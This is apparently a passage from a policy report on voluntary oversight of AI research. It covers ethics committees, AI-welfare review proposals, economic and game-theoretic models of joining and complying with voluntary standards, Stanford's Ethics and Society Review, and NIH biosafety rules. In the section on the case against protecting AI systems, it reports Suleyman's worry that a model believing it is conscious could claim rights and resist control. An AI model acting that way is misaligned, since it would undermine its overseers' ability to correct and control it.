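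Members of company committees told the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2021 that their committees often considered wider effects than university committees did. One committee returned to projects several times, and another had consulted more than 25 experts about a single biomedical project. But none of the committees had a lay or outside member. Some could halt a project, while others could only advise. Companies also tended to make outside experts sign confidentiality agreements, some of which never expire.

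Jordan would make some of this public through a register of AI projects, like the registers of clinical trials. Companies would probably object that a register would expose their trade secrets. She answers that drug companies already register their trials and still protect their commercial interests.

### Committees to protect the AI systems

All these committees mainly protect people. In 2019 the philosophers John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel proposed one to protect the systems that researchers build, in an essay for the magazine Aeon that Big Think republished. They expected researchers to soon build AI systems about as cognitively sophisticated as mice or dogs. Discussions of robot rights usually concern machines equal to humans, but less capable machines would probably come first and might deserve the protection that laboratory animals get. Research on animals and human stem cells already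 faced ethical review, but nobody was checking AI research for comparable harm.

Basl and Schwitzgebel accept that a system needs this protection only if it is conscious, meaning it has real experiences such as joy and suffering. Scientists disagree about what consciousness requires. On what the two philosophers call liberal views, the right organisation of information is enough, so a system might be conscious if it had a flexible model of itself in relation to its surroundings, could direct its attention and could plan ahead. On conservative views, consciousness may depend on specific biological features, such as a brain built much like a mammal's. If a liberal view is correct, researchers could make a machine suffer without knowing it, because the machine might be as unable as a mouse to tell them.

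The proposed committees would include AI designers, consciousness scientists, ethicists and interested members of the community. They would identify the ethical risks of new kinds of AI design and weigh them against the benefits of the research, much as animal care and stem cell committees do in their fields. Basl and Schwitzgebel thought such committees would probably approve all the AI research then under way, since most mainstream theories implied that no existing system was conscious. They still wanted the committees in place early. Basl told Callahan (2019), in *Does artificial intelligence deserve the same ethical protections we give to animals?*, that people usually write the rules only after an ethical catastrophe.

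Language models have since changed the problem, because a chatbot trained on human writing can describe suffering fluently whether or not it feels any. A committee could not rely on those descriptions and would need evidence about how the system works inside.

Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, wrote rules for whole organisations and did not design a committee. Conscium, a London company where Lappas works, funded the project. There are five principles:

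1. Organisations should give priority to research on understanding and assessing AI consciousness, in order to prevent mistreatment and suffering.
2. They should develop conscious systems only if this serves those aims, and only with effective ways of limiting suffering.
3. They should advance in phases towards systems that are more likely to be conscious.
4. They should share what they learn, except where it would help irresponsible people to build such systems.
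5. They should not make misleading or overconfident claims about creating conscious AI.

More than 100 people, including the actor and writer Stephen Fry and the academic Anthony Finkelstein, signed an open letter putting forward the principles (Taipei Times, 2025). Some signatories worked at Amazon and the advertising group WPP (Macao News, 2025), though an employee's signature does not bind the employer. Butlin and Lappas suggest that outside audits and non-executive directors could help hold an organisation to its commitments, but admit that strong incentives may defeat these measures. A participant at a workshop described in PRISM's *Confronting a Future with Conscious Machines* wanted the principles to cover accountability more fully.

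### The case against protecting AI systems

AI companies openly disagree about the moral status of their models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its model Claude. "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient," the company wrote, meaning a being whose interests matter for its own sake, but it considered the question serious enough to justify caution. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, denies that AI systems are conscious. He would oppose welfare measures like Anthropic's at Microsoft as long as he held his job, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

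Suleyman's main worry in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) is control. He argues that a model trained to think it might be conscious could come to act as though people owed it freedoms and protections. He thinks a system more capable than people will already be hard to control, and may be impossible to control if it also believes that it has rights.

This objection concerns what developers teach a model. A review committee instructs researchers and need not teach the model anything about itself. Butlin and Lappas also point out that conscious AI might arise by accident, so a company determined never to build it would still need a way to check for it. Suleyman seems to accept part of this. *微软AI负责人警告：别让AI拥有自己的意识* (2026), from the Chinese news site 新浪网, reports on a later essay in which he wrote that any evidence of AI consciousness must go to the public immediately, which would require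 somebody to look for that evidence first.

Butlin and Lappas add that some safeguards for AI systems protect people too. Building more complex systems in small steps, for example, would give researchers time to notice dangers to the systems or to people. But protecting AI systems can conflict with protecting people. Safety researchers routinely deceive models, put them under pressure and retrain them, and a committee that treated such tests as cruelty could leave people less safe. Animal care committees face a similar conflict and allow painful experiments when the expected benefit justifies them. An AI committee could do the same, though it would know far less about what its subjects feel, if they feel anything.

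### One project under two designs

The designs differ as follows.

| Design | Members | Projects reviewed | Main question | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | At least seven, with AI expertise and at least one outsider | AI research outside a list of exemptions, with closer review in higher risk groups | How might the project harm people, animals, the environment or national security? | Yes, from group 2 upwards |
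| Ada Lovelace Institute | Several disciplines, plus people the research may affect | AI and data science research, with repeated review if the risk is high | Are the methods ethical, and how might the work affect society? | Yes over methods, undecided over effects on society |
| Facebook, 2016 | Five employees | Sensitive projects that managers refer | Are the benefits clear and the risks dealt with? | Yes, by any member |
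| Basl and Schwitzgebel | AI designers, consciousness scientists, ethicists and community members | New kinds of AI design | Could the research harm the system itself, and is the risk worth taking? | Implied by the committees it copies |

Suppose a robotics company wants to train simulated robots to avoid damage. Each robot has a model of its own body and can direct its attention and plan ahead. Whenever it injures itself, it receives a strong negative signal that the researchers call pain. The company intends to run 10,000 copies for a month on computers with no internet connection, and no human volunteers take part.

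Jordan's committee would probably put this in group 1, because isolated simulations do not threaten anyone's judgement or welfare. The researchers could then notify the committee and start. A more cautious committee might choose group 2, reasoning that the methods will end up in real robots, but it would probably still approve the project. Jordan wanted one member to speak for AI systems as they became more capable, and that member might object. But her risk groups are based only on harm to people and animals, so the objection would not move the project into a higher group.

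Basl and Schwitzgebel's committee would spend much longer on it, because the robots have the features that liberal views associate with consciousness. As animal care committees do, its members might ask whether the company could learn as much with fewer copies or a weaker signal. They could insist on those changes, or refuse permission if the company had no good answer. A committee whose members held conservative views of consciousness would find nothing to protect and would approve the project unchanged, so the verdict would depend heavily on who had appointed the members.

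If the company removed the pain signal, connected the robots to the internet and let them copy themselves, Jordan's committee would have to send the project to national review, while Basl and Schwitzgebel's would have less reason to worry.

### Judging harm that is years away

All these designs face the objection that committee members have no agreed way of judging long-term harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that AI researchers had not developed a rigorous method for assessing the long-term effects of their work, and that committees were unsure which ethical principles to apply. Committees are inconsistent even on more familiar questions. The institute cites a 2011 survey of research on IRBs, which found that some boards had approved projects without conditions while others had demanded substantial changes to similar projects or rejected them.

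This is a good reason not to let a committee reject a project because of a guess about society in 20 years. It is a weaker argument against review itself, since members can often judge nearer dangers, such as whether a published model would help someone make a poison. The Ada Lovelace Institute has written fictional proposals for committees to practise on, and the first concerns chemical misuse.

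Criteria can also improve with use, as the NIH's containment rules for recombinant DNA did. An AI committee could learn by reviewing its decisions after two or three years. However, the effects of AI research are harder to trace than a laboratory infection, because they reach the public through products and have many other causes. A committee concerned with AI suffering would find it even harder to learn from its decisions, because later events might never reveal whether a system it had approved had suffered.

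### Committees on the company's payroll

The other objection is that a committee cannot stop the company that pays it. Google's experience gives this some support. In 2020 the company began asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before publishing on certain sensitive topics. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that in at least three reported cases, reviewers told researchers to "strike a more positive tone". When a public relations team takes part in ethics review, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision protected the public or the company.

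Universities also pay for the boards that review their own researchers, so payment alone does not show that a board lacks independence. Drug companies often use commercial review boards. Coons quotes Stephen Rosenfeld, who used to run one, as saying that people at first doubted that ethical review could be done for profit, because sponsors and scientists were paying for it and participants were not. He thinks the board members mean well but work within procedures set by the companies that convene them.

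A commercial review board can hold up a drug trial because American law generally forbids companies to test new drugs on people without a review board's approval. Most AI research faces no such rule. An AI company could make its committee harder to ignore by appointing outsiders for fixed terms, letting them choose which projects to examine, and publishing their refusals, but its managers could still overrule or abolish the committee. Jordan lists stacked membership, capture by powerful interests, and weak enforcement powers among the known hazards of review boards. She would place the whole system under a government agency strong enough to back the boards' decisions, so the system would no longer be voluntary.

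## Why organisations join a standard and why they comply

Complying with a voluntary standard takes money and time, and sometimes means giving up a promising project. Most research on why organisations accept these burdens concerns pollution, because there are thousands of factories to compare and regulators keep records on them. Far fewer companies train advanced AI, so the evidence from factories has to be applied to them with some care.

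### Benefits reserved for members

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, treat a voluntary programme as a club. Members pay the cost of meeting its standard and in return get a benefit that outsiders do not, mainly the right to advertise their membership. A factory could reduce its pollution on its own, but its customers and neighbours would find the improvement hard to check. A certificate they recognise gives them a reason to believe the factory's claim, so a firm may reduce pollution more as a member than it would alone.

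Potoski and Prakash tested this on ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard launched in 1996. A facility that wants the certificate must review its environmental practices, decide who is responsible for them and plan how to correct problems. Setting up such a system and paying for an outside audit cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. They studied 3,709 American facilities, 151 of which had the certificate by the end of 2001, and measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in breach of clean air rules.

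Certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. After adjusting for the kinds of facility that tend to join, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification cut the time in breach by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year. Most of this effect comes from the adjustment, which assumes, among other things, that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by affecting whether it joins. The study is therefore stronger evidence that certification reduces breaches than of how much it reduces them.

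The pattern of joining fits the club theory fairly well. Facilities were more likely to join if inspectors visited them often or if their neighbours were better educated. Facilities with mixed compliance records joined more often than those that always or never complied, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation.

Large rewards do not guarantee a large membership, however. Nash found that the government-run environmental programmes offering the most relief from regulation tend to have the fewest members. A likely reason is that the generous programmes are also hard to enter. Some government programmes admit only firms with a record of superior performance.

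### Heading off a law

Companies may also restrain themselves to avoid legislation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this in three steps. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to spend time and money organising and lobbying for a law. If they do, the companies lobby against them. Finally, the companies make and sell their products under the resulting rules.

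The companies can prevent a law by cutting pollution by less than it would require, but enough that consumers no longer think a law is worth organising for. If organising is very hard, consumers pose no threat and the companies do nothing. If it is very easy, keeping consumers out of politics may require such deep cuts that the companies would rather fight the law. Voluntary restraint is therefore most likely when the threat of a law is credible but hard to carry out.

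Maxwell and his co-authors applied the theory to 17 toxic chemicals whose release was then unregulated in the United States. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States with more members of conservation groups per head, which they took to indicate a stronger threat of regulation, had lower releases per dollar of industrial output. But federal law had required companies to report their releases since 1987, and the figures became public in 1989. Some companies may have cut pollution because the figures embarrassed them, whether or not they expected a law.

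In this model, successful self-regulation leaves both sides better off because neither has to pay for a political fight. That conclusion depends on companies being unable to reverse the measures they take. Maxwell and his co-authors have in mind measures such as a cleaner production process built into the factory. A promise about how to conduct AI research is much easier to withdraw once the threat of a law has passed.

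*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. So an industry has a good reason to adopt a standard, but also a reason to make it no stronger than it needs to be to avoid strict regulation.

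### A reputation shared by a whole industry

Outsiders often cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, so an accident at one company can damage the rest. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) compares this shared reputation to a fishery that any one boat can ruin for the others. The study measures shared reputation in the American chemical industry, using 92 accidents and the share prices of 735 firms between 1980 and 2000. The period includes the December 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, where gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people.

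Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3% over five days. The loss rose to about 1.1% in the years after Bhopal, then became negligible after the chemical industry launched its self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, at the end of the 1980s. Barnett and King checked whether the loss shrank because investors were forgetting Bhopal and found no sign of it, although a comparison over time within one industry cannot rule out every other cause.

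They also found that members of the programme were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident. Accidents at member companies had become less harmful to everyone else, so a chemical company could benefit without joining. A shared reputation explains why an industry would want a standard, but an individual company still needs its own reason to pay for it. In this case, the main trade association gave companies one by requiring its members to take part.

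### Liability and conviction

A company might join a standard hoping that a court will later accept its compliance as evidence of reasonable care. Joining can also increase its legal risk, because an audit may uncover violations that regulators or opponents in court can use against it. Potoski and Prakash tested whether this fear affected joining by comparing American states, about half of which had laws protecting companies that found violations through audits and promptly corrected them. Facilities in states with these laws were not significantly more likely to join ISO 14001, and the amount of environmental litigation in a state made no significant difference either.

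This is only weak evidence against the idea that legal risk drives the decision, because the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the state protections and companies may not have relied on them. The test also provides little evidence on whether a certificate helps a company already facing a lawsuit.

Companies can have a commercial reason to invest in safety even without liability. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies a general-purpose AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The paper assumes the supplier faces no liability for accidents and no direct damage to its reputation. The supplier may still invest in safety, because accidents cost its customers money and customers will pay more for a safer model. This incentive gives the supplier no reason to prevent harm that falls on people other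 than its customers.

Some people comply because they believe the rule is right. The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 delayed their own experiments, and Kate Adamala gave up her work towards a mirror cell. They may have gained some esteem from colleagues, but that was probably not their main reason. Conviction is especially valuable where nobody can check compliance, since a researcher who believes in a rule will follow it even when unobserved. It is less dependable in a company, where a convinced researcher still has to persuade managers who have other things to consider.

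### A simple model of joining and cheating

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these motives combine. Let B be the benefit open only to members, c the cost of complying, d the chance that someone detects a breach, and S the company's loss if that happens. A company that stays out neither gains nor loses anything. Suppose B is 15, c is 10 and S is 40.

| Choice | Payoff | If detection is 10% likely | If detection is 30% likely |
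|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign and comply | B − c | 5 | 5 |
| Sign and cheat | B − dS | 11 | 3 |

Complying is better than staying out when B is greater than c. It is better than signing and cheating when d times S is greater than c, which here requires a chance of detection above 25%. Increasing B attracts members but doesn't deter cheating, because cheats also receive B. Raising the penalty, S, can make up for poor detection. If S were 100, a detection rate just above 10% would be enough.

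A scheme with small benefits and poor detection may attract companies that plan to cheat and put off honest ones. If the benefit B were 8, an honest company would lose 2 by joining and would stay out. A company that planned to cheat would gain 4 by joining if the chance of detection were 10%.

The model so far leaves out benefits that outsiders share, such as avoiding a law or protecting the industry's reputation. Suppose averting a law is worth 40 to a company, its private benefits from joining are 6, and compliance still costs 10. If joining raises the chance of averting the law by 20 percentage points, that adds 8, so the total benefit is 14 and the company joins. If joining raises the chance by only 5 points, that adds 2, so the total is 8 and the company stays out.

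This is why small groups find it easier to adopt voluntary standards. Suppose an industry is certain to avert the law if every company joins, and each company that joins adds equally to the chance of success. With five companies, each adds 20 percentage points, so each joins. With 20 companies, each adds only 5 points, so none joins, although all of them would be much better off if they did. Each would gain 36 if all 20 joined (40 + 6 − 10), but a company that dropped out would gain 38, because the other 19 would still have a 95% chance of averting the law. Members of a small group can also watch one another more easily, which raises d.

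A small group of companies does not always have an advantage over a large one. Maxwell and colleagues agree that free riding worsens as an industry grows, but point out that the amount of restraint needed to head off a law may also rise or fall. They cite earlier research that found voluntary pollution cuts were more common in industries not dominated by a few large firms. Even in a large group, a company has a strong reason to join if its decision determines whether a law is passed, as it could if legislators would accept a voluntary standard in place of a law only when every company had signed.

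However, as Potoski and Prakash observe, a certificate that everyone holds no longer distinguishes anyone. A growing scheme may therefore become better at holding off a law while offering each member less private benefit. Even if a company has good reason to sign, the shared benefit will not make it comply if it can cheat unnoticed, because the public and legislators will see the same list of signatories either way.

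### A scheme with weak incentives: nanomaterials

In January 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to volunteer information about the nanomaterials they made, imported or used, because it did not know enough to assess the risks. Nanomaterials are engineered at a scale of roughly 100 billionths of a metre or less, where familiar substances can take on new properties. The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) describes in unusual detail who responded.

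The scheme had two parts. In the basic part, companies had six months to submit whatever information they already held. In the other, they agreed to help develop new test data. To promote the scheme, the agency contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and its staff spoke at over 30 meetings.

By the deadline, 16 companies and trade associations had reported on 91 materials. By December 2008, 29 had reported on 123 materials, and seven more companies had promised to report. Only four companies had agreed to help with new testing. The agency compared the submissions with two public databases of nanomaterials and nanotechnology products, and estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. Even when it counted different forms of the same chemical as one, nearly two-thirds of the chemicals were missing.

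These estimates are rough because the databases had not verified all the companies' claims and included some foreign products. The submissions that arrived were also incomplete. Most described a material's properties and uses, but very few included studies of its toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* complained that companies had also kept much of the information from the public by claiming it was confidential.

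The simple model would have predicted roughly this outcome. B was small, since a company got little more than a mention on the agency's website and perhaps some goodwill. The cost included staff time and the risk of exposing trade secrets. Reporting could also attract the regulator's attention, because the submissions helped the agency identify several companies that should already have filed legal notices about their carbon nanotubes and fullerenes. S was close to zero, because the scheme had no penalty for leaving something out. Testing cost more than sending in existing data, and far fewer companies volunteered for it.

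The threat of a law did not help much either. With so many companies involved, no company could expect its own report to decide whether the agency would impose mandatory rules. Some may have feared that better data would make regulation easier. Other explanations are possible, since many of the materials were still at the research stage and some firms may not have known about the scheme despite the publicity. But a similar British scheme, started in September 2006, had received only 11 submissions, two from universities.

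EPA nevertheless called its programme successful, because it had learned a good deal about how companies used and handled nanomaterials. But the same report concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily, and the agency began to consider compulsory reporting and testing.

An earlier EPA programme suggests that the nanomaterials programme lacked a way for outsiders to check companies' progress. In 1991 the agency asked companies to cut their releases of the 17 toxic chemicals that Maxwell and his co-authors studied. This programme also had no penalties, and offered only some favourable publicity and technical help. Yet releases of those chemicals fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, while releases of the other chemicals on the federal reporting list fell by 22%. The agency may have chosen chemicals that were easier to cut, and critics accused it of overstating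 its results. But companies already had to report their releases by law, so anyone could see which had made progress. With nanomaterials, the agency was still asking companies for the information that outsiders would have needed.

### Commitments in an AI race

Game theorists have used similar reasoning to study companies racing to develop AI. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the basic race. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which competitors can promise to be careful.

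Two teams develop a technology in rounds until one finishes and wins a large prize. A team either always takes safety precautions or never does. Precautions cost money and slow it down. In the main example, a careless team works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but risks a disaster that destroys everything it has gained.

If the prize is worth 1 and we ignore the much smaller earnings along the way, two careful teams get 0.5 each. Two careless teams also split the prize but reach it 1.5 times as fast, so without a disaster each gets 0.75 per unit of time. Two careless teams therefore do better than two careful ones as long as the chance of disaster is below one third.

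A careless team that faces a careful one wins the whole prize, worth 1.5. A team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless can expect 0.25 from being careful and 1.125 from being careless, before allowing for disaster. It will then be careless unless the chance of disaster is above about 78%. When that chance is between 33% and 78%, both teams would be better off if both were careful, but competition pushes them towards carelessness.

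Han and colleagues then let the teams promise to take precautions before the race starts. The promise takes effect only if both teams agree to it. If a team breaks its promise, either its rival or an outside institution can slow it down, but a rival that does so also loses some speed. A team that refuses to promise faces no penalty. The researchers calculated which strategies would become common in a population of 100 teams that tend to copy successful ones.

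When the risk was low, teams that openly refused to make the promise became the most common. At the lower risks within the range where the teams' interests conflict, the most common strategy was to make the promise, keep it if the rival also made it, and punish rivals that broke it. These teams raced against any rival that refused to promise, so refusing brought no advantage. At higher risks, careful teams were the most common. Where punishment slowed the punisher as much as the team it punished, some teams that made the promise and broke it survived, much as the simple model would predict.

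The paper's case for voluntary commitments is that they avoid over-regulation. A rule that punished every careless team would also discourage risk-taking that is beneficial in the model. With voluntary commitments, teams can still take those risks openly.

That argument depends heavily on the model's assumption that only the careless team suffers from a disaster. A race with a 30% chance of disaster can therefore count as a good outcome, which few people would accept if the disaster could harm the public. The model also assumes that a team can see when a rival has cheated and can slow that rival down. Han and colleagues suggest that contracts or damage to a cheat's reputation might do this, but a rival may never learn about a secret training run. Copying successful competitors also takes many races, while the most important race in AI might happen only once.

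*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a related game in which the risk again falls only on the company that takes it. In each round, two careful companies earn 1 each and two careless ones earn 2 each, but the careless ones face a growing risk of a setback. The paper reports that frontier language models playing the game adopted extreme policies, while human players were more varied. This is a reason to be wary of models in which every company reasons the same way.

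In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) treat the disaster as shared. Writing after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, they ask whether two companies that care only about profit would do so without government intervention.

Each company can develop at any speed from a complete pause to a full race. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company can at full speed. While the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits, and the further ahead it is, the greater the risk. A pause does not remove the risk at once, because the existing technology remains dangerous until safety research catches up.

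If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the company in the lead stops until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient companies both favour restraint.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that racing together would raise each company's profits by 20% a year, and that safety research moves at half the speed of racing. According to the paper's formula, the two companies would earn more by slowing to the pace of safety research if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 10% a year. Whether each would hold back also depends on how much it could gain by pulling ahead of the other. The threshold is so high because the companies count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that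 restraint would be easier if the companies also cared about the losses to society, which conviction could lead them to do.

The intermediate case is the most encouraging for voluntary standards. If each company would slow down as long as it expected the other to, a public commitment might create that expectation even without penalties. The commitment would then work somewhat like the standard for electrical plugs, which each manufacturer follows because it expects the others to.

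This requires the companies to know roughly how large the risk is, and AI developers disagree about that. The model also has only two companies, and its safety research advances at a fixed rate whatever they spend on it. Fudenberg and Koh do relax the assumption that each company can see the other's progress. When new capabilities stay hidden until a company deploys them, restraint is harder to sustain because a company can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. AI companies already use some models internally before releasing them, so a promise to slow down would be fragile unless they also disclosed their unreleased models.

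## Making funding, materials and computing conditional on compliance

Researchers find it much harder to ignore a voluntary standard if their funders or suppliers insist on it. Such a gatekeeper changes both sides of the simple model of joining, because a grant becomes a benefit open only to those who comply, and losing it becomes part of the penalty for cheating. This works only if the gatekeeper controls something researchers cannot easily get elsewhere, can see who is complying, and is willing to turn away work it would otherwise like to support.

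Research funders can make grants conditional on compliance, but do not always do so. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council can reject a proposal, or attach conditions to the grant, if reviewers find the ethics statement inadequate, according to UKRI's *Ethics statement examples*. However, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) found that funders' questions about the effects of research tended to focus on public benefit, which gave applicants little incentive to mention possible harm. Applicants could reasonably fear that mentioning it would help a rival win the grant.

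### How Stanford's Ethics and Society Review works

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in spring 2020 as a condition of grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the ESR was tied to funding because researchers were often looking for money, whereas most AI research at Stanford went ahead without review by an institutional review board.

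Applicants submit a statement with their proposal. For a small grant, the statement is usually about a page long. They first describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. For each risk, they then give a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and say how they will apply that principle in their own design. If a medical algorithm might work badly for Black patients, for example, the principle could be to audit all such algorithms for bias, and the team would explain how it will collect the data for an audit. The organisers added the second part of the statement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

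HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals and sends the ESR only those it wants to fund. At least two members of the ESR's panel read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and the other from a different discipline. The first panels included computer scientists, philosophers, sociologists, historians and medical researchers. Each reader rates the level of concern from 1 to 5 and writes comments. The researchers see the comments but not the scores or the readers' names.

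The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which teams must reply before it will recommend their grants. The chairs then handle the correspondence, partly to spare panel members a dispute with colleagues. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. HAI releases the money once the process is complete. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*.

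One team planned to build sensors to detect stress at work. The team recognised that an oppressive employer could use them for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked which design features would protect workers. After meeting one of the chairs, the researchers explained how they would protect their own data, but not what would happen once someone sold the technology. They finally promised to describe the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted this. It was a fairly weak safeguard, since a manufacturer could copy the sensor without the privacy features.

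The panel obtained more commitments from a team developing AI tutors. It asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room, test them with diverse students, and work with experts in educational equity throughout the project.

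### Results from the first year

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a reply from all six large projects and ten of the 35 seed grants, which together made up 39% of all proposals. Three of the seed projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and his colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants, and people from 23 of the 35 projects answered. All were willing to go through the process again, although 37% of those who had not had to reply to the panel would do so only if required. The ESR had influenced the design of their project, according to 58% of respondents, but the sample was small and the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. Of the six respondents who had to reply to the panel, four (67%) reported such an influence.

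In interviews with researchers from 15 projects, four people could name something specific they had changed, and one of them was rethinking the whole project around privacy. Six others expected the process to affect their work but had not got far enough to say how. Before anyone had read its statement, one engineer's team had spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology because its members didn't want to look foolish in front of the panel. The panel also raised new issues on 26 of the 35 seed proposals.

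The study shows that researchers will tolerate a compulsory review of this length, and that the review gets them to discuss harms they had not considered. It does not show that the ESR made the research less harmful. It did not compare the projects with similar ones that skipped the review, or follow them to see whether the teams kept their promises. Nobody had recorded the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied to HAI because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The survey relied on researchers' own accounts of what had influenced them, and some of them would probably want more money from HAI later.

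Funders would learn more from a randomised trial. For instance, HAI could send a random half of its lower-risk proposals through the full process and have outsiders compare the finished projects. Bernstein and his colleagues suggest a simpler test, giving the same proposal to different panel members to see whether their judgements are consistent.

It is also unclear why the panel never refused anyone. Discussion may have resolved every serious problem, but at least one member wanted to veto several projects, and HAI had kept the right to overrule the panel. Of the 26 researchers who answered, 20 agreed that the panel should be able to reject proposals. Some engineers were more hesitant in the interviews, and one argued that ethical concerns about a project's results could make the research more important to do.

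### What Stanford changed over five years

Many researchers had complained that the form gave them little guidance. Later instructions list common risks, each with an example of a principle and a safeguard. They also tell applicants to leave out risks to research participants, which are the IRB's responsibility but had appeared in 14 of the first 35 statements. By the 2021–22 academic year, the panel included staff as well as faculty.

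In a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large federal funder of American research, Stanford HAI (2024) described a more structured process. Applicants now fill in a template with questions such as whose interests the project excludes and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions. The panel is meant to coach researchers, but this was difficult at first because academics tended to act as critical reviewers. Staff also record the risks and safeguards in every proposal. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61%.

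By November 2024 the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. One team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realised from the examples in the instructions that someone could use the tool to design poisons. The researchers promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted them to do more. After consulting federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, the team found the existing guidance inadequate and voluntarily returned to the ESR for advice. The ESR then began to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

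The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) was still compulsory in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each, requires a one-page ESR statement and lists the ESR's recommendation among the selection criteria. If the panel thinks a project's benefits do not outweigh its risks even with the available safeguards, it tells the funder.

Checking what teams do after they receive the money has proved harder. In 2021 the organisers were arranging for researchers to update their ethics statements in their annual reports to HAI. The 2026 call requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not specifically require it to cover the promised safeguards, so a team that dropped one might escape notice.

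Researchers who dislike the process can also apply for funding elsewhere. Bernstein and his colleagues reasonably cite this in answer to the charge that the ESR threatens academic freedom, but it also means that a determined researcher can avoid the review. A national funder would be harder to avoid. In its 2024 letter, the Stanford group urged the NSF to ask all applicants about possible harm to society, as it already asks them about benefits.

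### The NIH rule that covers other people's money

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) applies its guidelines on recombinant DNA to some research it does not fund. An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research must ensure that all its research of this kind complies, "irrespective of the source of funding". If one laboratory at a university has an NIH grant to modify bacteria, and another does similar experiments with money from a drug company, both must follow the guidelines.

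Nova Southeastern University's *NIH Guidelines Overview* explains that the guidelines are this broad because biosafety is of little use unless everyone at an institution practices it. A dangerous microbe can infect people in the next laboratory regardless of who funded the experiment.

If a privately funded laboratory at the university breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end NIH funding for other recombinant DNA research there, or require advance approval for some or all of those projects. Colleagues may lose their grants because of one careless scientist, so the university has a strong reason to watch laboratories that NIH would struggle to monitor directly. Anyone may report a violation, and the university must then act on it and send NIH a full report.

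NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* now requires institutions to post on a public website the minutes of biosafety committee meetings held since June 2025, with some redactions. A draft policy that NIH (2026) published for comment in August would extend the rules to research on naturally occurring microbes that cause human disease, and require each institution to promise compliance in writing every four years. Institutions would have to publish their reports of accidents, including minor ones that they need not send to NIH. The draft would also allow committees to let one or a few members approve certain lower-risk experiments. Compliance would remain a condition of NIH funding.

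A similar rule for AI might require any university that accepts a large public grant for AI to review all its advanced AI projects, including company-sponsored ones. This would close one loophole in a scheme like Stanford's. It would also be expensive for universities with hundreds of AI projects, most of them harmless, so the rule would need exemptions like those for routine DNA work.

### Companies outside the NIH rule

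A company that takes no NIH money for recombinant DNA research can ignore NIH's guidelines for that research unless a law or contract requires it to follow them. NIH encourages such companies to comply anyway and has adapted the procedures to make this easier.

Most of the changes protect trade secrets. A company can mark information as confidential when it submits documents to NIH, and the agency will consult it before publishing a notice about the project or releasing the documents. The company can also ask for a ruling beforehand on whether NIH would have to disclose a record to anyone who requested it. If the company dislikes the answer, NIH returns the papers without keeping a copy. The rules on conflicts of interest are also looser. Members of a company's biosafety committee, except the outside members, may help approve a project in which they have a direct financial interest, provided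 they do not work on it.

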